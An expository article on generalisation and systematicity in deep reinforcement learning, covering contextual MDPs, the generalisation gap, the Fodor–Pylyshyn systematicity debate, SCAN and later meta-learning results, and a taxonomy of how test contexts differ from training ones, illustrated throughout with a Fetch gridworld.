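# Systematicity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Kinds of Generalisation and the Tests That Separate Them

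## Policies, environments and how generalisation is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the program's actions, and training adjusts the network to increase the reward. Such systems have played StarCraft II, driven simulated racing cars and controlled the magnetic field around a fusion plasma. However, Biedenkapp (2026) observes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that they typically cannot transfer to settings even slightly different from the one they trained in. Researchers who study generalisation measure how well a trained network handles situations it did not meet in training. Systematicity, a term from cognitive science, is the part of generalisation that involves handling new combinations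 of familiar pieces.

*Fetch*, a small test environment from the Farama Foundation, is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent stands in a square room, at most eight cells by eight in the standard versions. The largest version holds three objects, each a key or a ball in one of six colours. A line of text called the mission names the target, for instance "fetch a red ball". At each step the agent takes one action: turning left, turning right, moving forward or picking up what is in front of it.

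The state is the full condition of the room at one moment, including the agent's position and heading and the location of every object. The observation is the part the agent receives, here its heading, the mission and a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Picking up the right object earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). Picking up the wrong object or running out of steps ends the attempt with a reward of 0. With a limit of 100 steps, success after 20 steps earns 0.82 and success after 80 earns 0.28.

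One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Fetch gives a reward only at the end, so its return is that single reward. Other tasks give rewards along the way, and the return is their sum, often with later rewards weighted less. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It may be probabilistic, so that in a given spot the agent goes forward 70% of the time and left 30% of the time.

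### From one environment to a family of them

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T and a distribution p over starting states. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Fetch meets this condition because the agent's next position depends on where it stands and which way it faces, not on its earlier route. The best policy has the highest expected return, averaged over starting states.

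A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations O and an observation function φ that maps each state to what the agent receives. For example, a ball behind the agent is part of the state but missing from the observation. Because memory helps in such tasks, the policy may depend on the whole history of the episode, usually through a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

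Both definitions describe a single environment, but generalisation in the sense used here requires a family of environments. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) defined such a family in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, which stay constant during a visit and affect how the visitor responds. They called such a constant the context, and defined a contextual MDP (CMDP) as a rule that assigns an MDP to every context, where all the MDPs share the same states and actions.

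Hallak and colleagues argued against adding the context to the state because no action turns one visitor into another, so the enlarged state space would split into parts with no path between them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, nevertheless wrote the state as a pair (c, s′), where c is the fixed context and s′ is the part that changes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the pair, along with a distribution p(c) over contexts and the condition that the transition function T assigns zero probability to any change in c within an episode. A practical advantage of the pair is that the observation function can specify whether the agent sees the context.

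The context can enter a CMDP at four points, and Fetch, with a little imagination, illustrates them all:

- It can set the start state, so that the objects lie in different cells.
- It can alter the dynamics, for example with a polished floor on which "forward" sometimes carries the agent two cells.
- It can alter the observation function, so that the same room appears with dark tiles where it had light ones.
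- It can alter the reward, so that the red ball pays in one context and the blue key in another.

In the actual Fetch environment, a single random seed determines both the layout and the target. Other environments vary less than they appear to. According to *Explore-Go* (2024), the levels of several Procgen and Minigrid games differ only in their starting state, because a level's layout is part of the state and the rules stay the same across levels.

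A simulator may use a seed to decide chance events within an episode, such as when the agent slips. Kirk and colleagues do not count that seed as context, since nobody controls such events in the real world, but how slippery the floor is would be context.

Some contexts are useless to train on unless the agent can observe them. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example with two contexts and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, where the reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 otherwise. If the contexts are equally likely, a policy that does not observe the context averages a reward of one half, however long it trains. Fetch would have the same problem without its mission text. With three different objects, each equally likely to be the target, no policy could pick the right one more than a third of the time. The designers included the mission, which is part of the context, in the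 observation so that one policy can serve every target.

### Training contexts and test contexts

For much of the field's history, generalisation meant coping with new states in one fixed environment. Backgammon has fixed rules and about 10²⁰ positions, and Gerald Tesauro's learning program of the 1990s could encounter only a tiny fraction of those positions in training. It played well because its network applied what it had learned to similar positions. The equivalent in Fetch is an agent in a single room entering a corner it has not visited before.

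Kirk and colleagues study a newer sense of generalisation, in which a policy trains on some environments from a family and then has to act in others. They point out that the field's usual benchmarks, such as Atari games and the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine, tested a policy in the same environment where it had trained. A policy could score well there while memorising a great deal, and such policies often failed when a new random seed changed the starting conditions.

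They define the newer problem using a CMDP and two sets of its contexts, C_train and C_test. The goal is to learn, from a fixed amount of experience in C_train, a policy that maximises expected return over C_test. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, is typical in scale. The policy trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is tested on levels sampled from all those the generator can make. Other designs choose the test contexts more deliberately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one test set inside the range of the training contexts and another outside it.

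The test is zero-shot, meaning that the agent neither trains in the test contexts nor sees data from them beforehand, and its network weights stay frozen while it acts. A policy with memory may still adjust within an episode. For example, a Fetch agent that overshoots twice on a polished floor can start to compensate, provided its memory is reset before the next episode.

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for the training contexts need not be the best bet for new ones, even when both come from the same distribution. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. Peeking through all the habitat windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Each zoo also has a hand-drawn map, and the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo, using the map is worse than peeking if the robot reads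 it correctly less than 95% of the time. The map contains all the necessary information, but an agent with few training zoos cannot reliably extract it, so for that agent a fully observed task becomes, in effect, a partially observed one.

They also ran a version of the problem in which an agent saw a picture of a garment and had to name its category, losing a point for each wrong guess and guessing again until it was right. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. This is ideal on training pictures, where the answer is always correct, but when the network misclassifies a new picture, the agent repeats the same mistake at every step. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that worked through the remaining labels by elimination, matched it in training and beat it on the test pictures, so training return alone could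 not have separated the three.

### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of the difference is the generalisation gap. For a policy π, with R standing for expected return averaged over a set of contexts, the formula is:

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

If a Fetch agent averages 0.80 in its 200 training rooms and 0.50 in new rooms, its gap is 0.30. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports gaps of comparable size on the Procgen games Maze (38.8%), Jumper (27.5%) and Miner (13.1%) after training on 200 levels. For policies trained only to explore, with no reward for completing the level, it reports gaps of 1.7%, 8.5% and 4.3%. These smaller gaps measure how well exploration carries over to new levels and are no evidence that the exploring policies can complete them.

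An agent can fail completely and still have a generalisation gap of zero. A Fetch agent that only ever turns left, for example, earns 0 in both training and testing. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random will also have a gap near zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore proposes reporting every gap alongside a floor, which is the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels. On unseen levels, five of the eight Procgen policies in the study scored clearly above the floor, while the policy for the game Heist was indistinguishable from it.

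The result also depended on how the experimenter chose actions from the network's output. In Miner, a policy that sampled actions from the network's probabilities scored 5.1 times the floor on unseen levels. When the same network always took its most probable action, it scored below the floor in every run. Of the twelve codebases that Keshari audited, nine sampled actions during evaluation without explicitly choosing to, so two published generalisation gaps may differ for reasons unrelated to learning.

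A policy can have a small generalisation gap even though it has learned to perform well on the wrong distribution of levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) examines methods that generate extra training levels. The resulting policies tended to do well on the kinds of level the methods had generated, but they did badly on both the original training set and the test levels, which kept the gap small.

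The formula also assumes that the two sets of contexts are about equally hard. Suppose a Fetch agent never picks up the wrong object and needs 20 steps on average in its training rooms, for a return of 0.82. If the test rooms are larger and it needs 40 steps, its return drops to 0.64, a gap of 0.18 even though it made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the test rooms are smaller, so that a correct fetch takes 5 steps and gives a return of 0.955, but the agent picks up the wrong object in 14% of rooms. Its test return is then 0.86 × 0.955, or about 0.82, so there is almost no gap despite the errors.

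Comparing each return with the best one possible in the same context corrects for much of this. Hallak and colleagues use such a measure, called regret, which is the return of an agent that knows the context and acts optimally in it, minus the return of the agent being tested. The optimal agent also needs more steps in a larger room, so most of the penalty for size cancels out. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return for every context, which is easy to work out in a gridworld but rarely feasible for a video game or a robot.

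Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the generalisation gap as a supplement. They do see a case for choosing an algorithm by its gap. If algorithm A has the higher test return but a much larger gap than algorithm B, a practitioner might choose B for a new setting because its performance there should stay closer to its training performance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because A will still have the higher return if the new setting resembles the test contexts. B has an advantage only if the new setting also differs from the test contexts, and a gap measured on those contexts is then uncertain evidence of performance in the new setting.

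Even a well-measured gap is an average, so different failures can produce the same gap. One Fetch agent might get lost in unfamiliar rooms, while another might navigate perfectly but pick up the wrong object whenever the mission pairs a colour with a shape it never saw together in training. Both could have a gap of 0.30, and only a test that changes the rooms and the pairings separately would distinguish them. *Before We Adapt* (2026) takes this approach with agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings. It makes controlled changes to the physical context and to the form of the observations to find which factors limit zero-shot reuse.

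## Systematicity: the idea from cognitive science

A Fetch agent that can fetch red balls and blue keys but fails at "fetch a red key" has a gap that people do not seem to have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called the absence of such gaps systematicity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they used the systematicity of human thought to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network even at the level where it represents facts and draws conclusions.

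### The argument of 1988

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". To show why this needs explaining, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because any entry can be memorised without the others. No native speaker has this kind of gap. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, in that a speaker may know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how words combine.

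The argument has four steps:

1. Sentences have parts. If English allows the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, then "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" are all sentences. Whoever has mastered the pattern gets all four at once.
2. Thoughts come in the same families. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, and nobody can think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John.
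3. The explanation that works for sentences also works for thoughts. The mental representations behind the two thoughts must contain the same parts, and each part must mean the same thing in both.
4. Connectionist networks have no such parts. A node might carry the label "John loves Mary", but the label only helps the reader of the diagram. A link between two nodes means that activity in one affects activity in the other, never that one is part of the other. A network with a node for the first thought therefore need not have one for the second.

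Fodor and Pylyshyn held that spreading a representation over many units made no difference to step 4. They concluded that connectionism allows for "punctate" minds, which could think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else. Since no such minds exist, they thought connectionism must be wrong about the mind, although a symbolic mind might still run on a network as its hardware.

Earlier arguments for structured representations relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity relies only on everyday facts about ordinary speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn also applied the argument to animals, betting that no creature could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle yet be unable to learn to choose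 the one in which the triangle is larger.

A connectionist could answer by building only networks that have both nodes or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this insufficient, because anyone who says that all minds are systematic must also explain why they are. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to do so. But a table can just as easily have three entries, so it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either a network fails to reproduce systematic behaviour, or it succeeds by implementing a symbolic system, in which case the symbolic system is what explains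 the behaviour.

Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can also have gaps in its systematicity, if its designer writes a rule that restricts some names to first position. They argue that such a rule needs extra mechanisms, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. Their argument is therefore about defaults, and a network's defaults might come from its training as well as its architecture.

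### Two replies

Paul Smolensky, one of the leading connectionists, accepted that networks had to account for systematicity and proposed a way to give their representations parts. His method represents each role in a sentence and each thing that fills it as a list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists together. Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives a two-by-two grid, called a tensor product, and adding the grids gives the whole thought:

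- John loves Mary: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- Mary loves John: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

Adding the lists for John and Mary would give (1, 1) in both cases, so the sum would not show who loves whom. Multiplying the grid by the lover role recovers the lover, John in the first case and Mary in the second. Any filler can occupy any role, so a network that can represent one thought can represent the other.

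Critics could still ask whether this was a rival to the symbolic account or an implementation of it. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it was generally unclear whether Smolensky's model and others like it met the challenge. Smolensky also held that the representation of a word such as "coffee" shifts with its context, and Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that reasoning depends on stable meanings. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. That conclusion is guaranteed only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises.

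Other critics denied that people are as systematic as the argument assumes. Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted exceptions such as "kicked the bucket", whose meaning does not come from its parts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) measured people's systematicity directly by teaching 25 adults an invented language from 14 examples. Their answers to new phrases followed the rules 80.7% of the time.

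Defenders reply that a person can have a systematic ability and still make mistakes when using it, through inattention or limited memory. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that people are systematic hard to refute, and a fair comparison has to allow the same kind of explanation for networks' errors.

### Hadley's levels

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, graded networks by how new the sentences they could handle were, based on whether training had included each word in the position where the test used it.

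A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences as long as every word appeared during training in every position it can occupy. A quasi-systematic network can also handle sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" appeared during training as the object of a simple sentence like "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where it never appeared during training.

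Hadley argued that people reach the strong level early. A child at the zoo hears "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one", using "otter" as a subject without having heard it used that way.

The networks of the time had shown much less systematicity. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained one on 1,750 of the 2,000 active and passive sentences that can be made from ten nouns and ten verbs, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Hadley pointed out that each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have omitted a noun from a position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the researchers chose the test sentences at random. The test therefore showed only weak systematicity.

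The same reasoning applies to the red key. A Fetch mission has one slot for a colour and one for a shape, and the agent has already seen "red" in the first and "key" in the second during training. An agent that passes this test has shown weak systematicity, and Fetch's missions cannot test for anything stronger.

### SCAN: holding out combinations

Machine-learning researchers turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's observation into a test by withholding certain combinations from training and checking whether a network could handle them. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known early example, SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands generated from 13 words. The network translates each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP and "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The network learns from correct translations and no agent carries out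 the actions, so SCAN involves no reinforcement learning.

Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, then the standard design for translation. The best result on each test was as follows:

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
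| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, training included every combination of the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The random test corresponds roughly to Hadley's weak level, and the "jump" test is much closer to his strong level.

The network did much better with "turn left" than with "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of many other commands, including "walk left", which gave the network practice using it in context. The action JUMP occurred only in the translation of "jump" by itself.

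Even networks that did well with "turn left" made odd errors. One typical network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Adding combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones gradually, to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. If the system had found the rule, its accuracy would have risen abruptly from near zero to near perfect.

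Whether the "jump" test was fair is debatable. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network that has seen "jump" only in isolation may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced tests that put words already seen in other combinations into new ones, such as "jump around right". Networks generalised considerably more on these tests, but still not as they would if they were following a rule.

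### Training for systematicity

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning problems governed by similar rules. Their 2023 paper did this and called the method meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode used a different invented language, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network received a set of worked examples and one new phrase to interpret. The phrase combined an operation with a word that the examples showed only in isolation, so the network had to recombine known pieces. At test time its weights were frozen, and it had to work out a new language from the examples alone.

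The network was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. On the task given to the 25 adults, it followed the rules in 82.4% of sampled answers, compared with 80.7% for the adults. The network from the best training run scored 100% when it gave only its most probable answers. The method also reduced errors to below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test. The network's mistakes resembled human ones, but this is weaker evidence, because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in the training targets at about the rate people made them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports similar success with pairs of colours and animals that were missing from the examples.

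Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, countered that such systems manage these tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a version of the network that was trained only on rule-following answers and that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the worked examples the same and changed the phrase the network had to interpret. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to meanings and 25 incorrectly under every assignment.

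The network sometimes failed on phrases very similar to ones it could interpret. Suppose that "red" is the word the examples show only in isolation. The network could interpret "red surround red after red thrice" but often failed on "green surround red after red thrice". On the second phrase it gave the intended answer for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a second reading of the phrase also counts. A systematic learner's accuracy should not depend on which colour a word names, but the network gave the intended answer 16% of the time when the isolated word meant yellow and 62% when it meant green.

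The network also failed on unfamiliar rules. In training, operations had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, even though four is well within the trained range. Lake and Baroni had reported that their best run could infer rules absent from training, but this ability was evidently limited.

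Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases, although they strongly suspect that people would do better. They conclude that current networks without built-in symbolic constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments are too narrow to support this claim, because they tested only transformers trained on this one family of invented languages. The only large language model result they cite is GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

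Their other objection, which holds whatever the scores, is that Lake and Baroni showed that a certain kind of training can produce systematic behaviour, but not why it must. The later failures suggest that such training need not produce it, since modest changes to the mix of training rules removed much of the ability.

### Five forms of compositional generalisation

By the late 2010s, researchers were using "compositional" for several different abilities. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separated five of them in *Compositionality decomposed* and designed a test for each. Kirk and colleagues applied the list to reinforcement learning and illustrated three of the five with a block-stacking agent.

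- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. The test uses pairs of words that each appeared in training, but never together. The block-stacking agent shows it by building new configurations once it has mastered the basics.
- Productivity is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training, as in SCAN's test with longer action sequences. For the agent, it means stacking more blocks or building more complex structures.
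- Substitutivity is the ability to treat synonyms alike. The test replaces a word with an invented synonym and checks whether the output changes. The agent's equivalent is a block in a new colour, which stacks just like the old ones.
- Localism concerns whether a network works out the meaning of each part before combining them. In 14 − (2 + 3), replacing the bracket with 5 should change nothing. The test compares the output for a whole expression with the output when the network has to process the parts separately first.
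- Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule where an exception holds, as when a child says "goed" for "went". Hupkes and colleagues plant exceptions in the training data and watch whether the network at first applies the rule to them anyway. They count this mistake as evidence that the network has learned the rule.

An agent could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might be able to stack four familiar blocks in any arrangement but be unable to add a fifth, so the term "compositional generalisation" is vague unless the researcher specifies which form they mean.

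Hupkes and colleagues also changed the question about systematicity to whether the parts and rules a network uses are the ones that underlie the data. They did so because any network that handles inputs it never saw must be recombining something by some rule. The SCAN network that could handle "turn left twice" but not "turn left" at the end of the same command was using a different rule from the one underlying the data.

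### What a held-out combination can show

Researchers have borrowed the first of the five forms to test policies. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, for example, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) asked an agent to lift objects that it had only learned to find. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation, because each test value occurred in training, but not in that combination.

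Suppose a researcher trains a Fetch agent on nine of the twelve pairings of colour and shape, and it then reliably fetches the other three. It cannot have fetched those three by memorising a response for each target, since it never trained on them. The result shows that the agent can handle these three pairings, and it is reasonable evidence about similar ones. The evidence weakens quickly as combinations become less similar, given that Lake and Baroni's network could fail on a phrase that differed by one word from one it handled.

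The result would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a mind with one ability must have the other. Hupkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Liška and colleagues (2018) that shows why. Liška's group trained many networks to apply simple lookup tables one after another, changing only the random numbers from which each network started. Only a very small fraction learned to combine the tables correctly. Those few would have passed a held-out test, but their success gave no assurance that the next network trained the same way would pass.

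## The survey's taxonomy: what changes, and how far it is from training

A researcher who withholds red keys from a Fetch agent during training chooses what to vary and how far the test is from training. Here the target varies, rather than the room or the floor, and the test combines a colour and a shape that the agent has seen only separately. The two choices are independent, since the researcher could vary the target but test a colour that never occurred in training, or test new combinations but vary the room.

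Kirk and colleagues' survey (journal version 2023) classifies tests of generalisation by what changes and how far it is from training. It treats a benchmark as an environment plus an evaluation protocol. The environment determines what can vary, and the protocol specifies the training contexts, the test contexts and the amount of training, so one environment can support many tests.

### What varies

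Each of the four parts of a CMDP that a context can affect gives a kind of variation. Informal descriptions of generalisation tend to mention new states, new observation features and new tasks, which leaves out dynamics. A self-driving car would face all four:

| Kind of variation | What differs between contexts | Informal name | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situations the agent starts from or can reach | New states | An unfamiliar city |
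| Dynamics | The effects of actions | None in common use | An icy road |
| Observation | How the same situation looks | New observation features | Night or fog |
| Reward | What counts as success | New tasks | A different destination |

"New task" is the least precise of these names, because researchers often call any new context a task, including a new level of a game. Strictly, a task is new only if the reward has changed.

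When the reward varies, the designer must also give the agent some indication of its goal, such as Fetch's mission text. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) named the underlying requirement that a single policy could be optimal in every context. According to Kirk and colleagues, this requirement is fairly simple to check for most state and observation variation, but often difficult or impossible for reward variation.

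Changes in dynamics can break the requirement too. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark, introduced in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, includes simulated robots whose motors push one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others. A policy that has no memory and does not observe the context must fall well short of the best possible return in at least one context. Memory lets a policy avoid this by first testing which way a motor pushes.

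The kind of variation also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the state. Moving a wall in a Fetch room by one cell changes only the state if the state includes the layout. If the state includes only the agent's position, the move changes the dynamics, because the action "forward" now has a different effect in the cells beside the wall.

Changing a single physical quantity can also change two parts of the problem. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses a pendulum that the agent must bring to a goal angle. The context specifies a torque, and the goal is the angle at which that torque would hold the pendulum still against gravity. For a pendulum with a mass and length of 1 and a torque of 1, the goal is about 12 degrees from vertical when gravity is 10, and about 24 degrees when gravity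 is 5. Changing gravity therefore changes both how the pendulum swings and which angle earns the most reward.

*Before We Adapt* divides contexts differently, into behavioural and physical parts. The behavioural part covers the rules, such as what actions do and what earns reward, while the physical part covers layout, geometry and location. This division suits agents that keep learning, since an agent that moves to a new building should be able to keep its knowledge of the rules. It is less useful for diagnosing failures, because it puts dynamics and reward in the same category.

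### How far the test values are from the trained ones

Kirk and colleagues explain distance from training with an example that has two factors, friction and gravity. In the training contexts, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, these contexts form two sides of a square, which meet at the corner (1, 1). The agent never trains inside the square. There are three kinds of test:

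- Interpolation uses values within the trained ranges, in combinations that training covered.
- Combinatorial interpolation uses values that training covered separately but never together.
- Extrapolation uses at least one value outside its trained range.

Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as testing inside the convex hull of the training set but outside the set itself. The convex hull is the region that a rubber band would enclose if someone stretched it around the training contexts. This description conflicts with their own examples, which are all of the contexts below except (0.9, 0.9):

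| Friction, gravity | Kind of test | Inside the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation | No |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Combinatorial interpolation | No |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Extrapolation in friction | No |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation in both | No |

The hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). Friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 at every point in the triangle, but only to 1.4 at (0.5, 0.9) and 1 at (0.5, 0.5), so both points lie outside. Only the definition based on separate values fits these examples. It also fits the idea of systematicity better, because an agent at (0.5, 0.5) meets two familiar values together for the first time, like a Fetch agent sent for a red key.

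For a continuous factor such as friction, a test counts as interpolation if its value falls within the trained range. If training covered friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, a test at 0.75 would still be interpolation. The same applies to counts, such as the number of objects in a room. Colours have no order, so a test cannot interpolate between red and blue. It can only repeat a trained colour, put it in a new combination or introduce a colour absent from training.

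Combinatorial interpolation tests systematicity for every kind of variation. The new combination could be low friction with low gravity, a familiar wall colour under familiar lighting, or a familiar colour and shape in a mission. However, these factors do not all combine in the same way. In Fetch, a red key is something that is both red and a key, whereas friction and gravity interact.

Suppose a robot slides 1 metre before stopping when friction and gravity are both 1. The sliding distance is inversely proportional to friction times gravity, so halving either one gives 2 metres and halving both gives 4. An agent that added the extra distance from low friction to the extra distance from low gravity would be right in every training context, but it would expect 3 metres when both are halved. Training could not correct this error because the two factors never vary together in it. Kirk and colleagues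 accordingly expect generalisation to be easier if training includes some joint variation. An agent may therefore fail on a new combination of physical factors because it lacked evidence, rather than because it cannot recombine what it has learned.

Kirk and colleagues use extrapolation along an ordered factor to test productivity, which stretches the meaning of "productivity". Stacking a fifth block after training on four repeats an operation the agent already knows, but walking under half the training gravity may require different movements, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

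Whether a test involves extrapolation can also depend on how the agent's observations describe the situation. *Before We Adapt* trained agents' predictive models in one room of a four-room gridworld, then measured how well the models predicted the next observation in the other rooms. When the observations gave the agent's coordinates and heading, errors grew, especially for positions further outside the trained range. When the observations gave distances to nearby obstacles, errors stayed much more stable. When the observations combined both, errors fell in between.

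An identical room in another part of the grid has unfamiliar coordinates but familiar distances, so only the agent that receives coordinates has to extrapolate. The main comparison changed both location and layout, so the researchers added tests that changed only one. They regard the result for distances as optimistic because they chose observations that would barely change when a room moved.

### Classifying tests by what they modify

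*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) proposes another scheme, which sorts methods for improving generalisation by whether they modify the training algorithm, the rewards, the observations, the dynamics or the policy's choice of actions. Most of these modifications can also serve as tests. For instance, a researcher can randomly recolour the images during training to make a policy more robust, or only after training to measure how robust it is.

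Korkmaz's categories for rewards, observations and dynamics match three of Kirk and colleagues' four kinds of variation. Korkmaz has no separate category for new starting states, but includes changes to the policy, such as making the agent act at random on some steps. A modification may also depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. This allows an adversary that watches the agent and alters its observations at the worst moment. A CMDP context cannot represent such an adversary because the context stays constant throughout an episode.

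Korkmaz's scheme records what a test changes but not how far the change is from training. For a policy trained on slightly recoloured images, tests with slight and extreme recolouring fall into the same category. The scheme therefore cannot distinguish a test of systematicity from a test of extrapolation, although it is useful for describing disturbances within an episode.

### Seeds and controllable factors

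To test a particular combination of values, a researcher must be able to set them. In many environments this is impossible because a single random seed determines everything about a level. Kirk and colleagues call this procedural content generation and contrast it with controllable environments, where the researcher directly sets factors such as friction or the number of objects.

With seeds alone, the researcher can choose how many levels to train on but not what they contain. This leaves three protocols:

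- Train on one level and test on all levels. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-generated benchmark that does this, probably because it is so difficult.
- Train on a small set of levels and test on all levels. Procgen's standard protocol, with its 200 training levels, is of this kind.
- Train on all levels except a few, and test on those few. Researchers commonly use this protocol with Minigrid, the suite that includes Fetch.

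The last protocol tests for little more than memorisation. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless recommend it as the standard for reinforcement learning in general, because it improves on testing a policy in the environment where it trained.

None of the three protocols can isolate a single factor. A new seed may change the layout, the number of enemies and the background together, so if the return falls, researchers cannot tell which change caused it. They also cannot easily confirm that a combination in the test levels was absent from training.

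Sorting the levels after generating them is a partial solution. In Fetch, a researcher could discard every training seed whose mission names a red key. Red keys might still appear in the remaining rooms as distractors, so the researcher would have to decide whether to discard those rooms too. Sorting is manageable in Fetch because a program can read the mission and list the objects. In a more complex game, the researcher might have to label levels by hand or take the generator apart.

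Controllable environments avoid this problem, but the protocol still has to separate the factors. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the force of each push, the pole's length and its mass can vary. One version kept all three at their defaults, and another drew each from a range around its default. An "extreme" version drew each factor from above or below its range, covering all eight combinations of high and low values. A policy trained on the ordinary ranges must extrapolate in all three factors at once in the extreme version, so its failure there would not show which factor was responsible.

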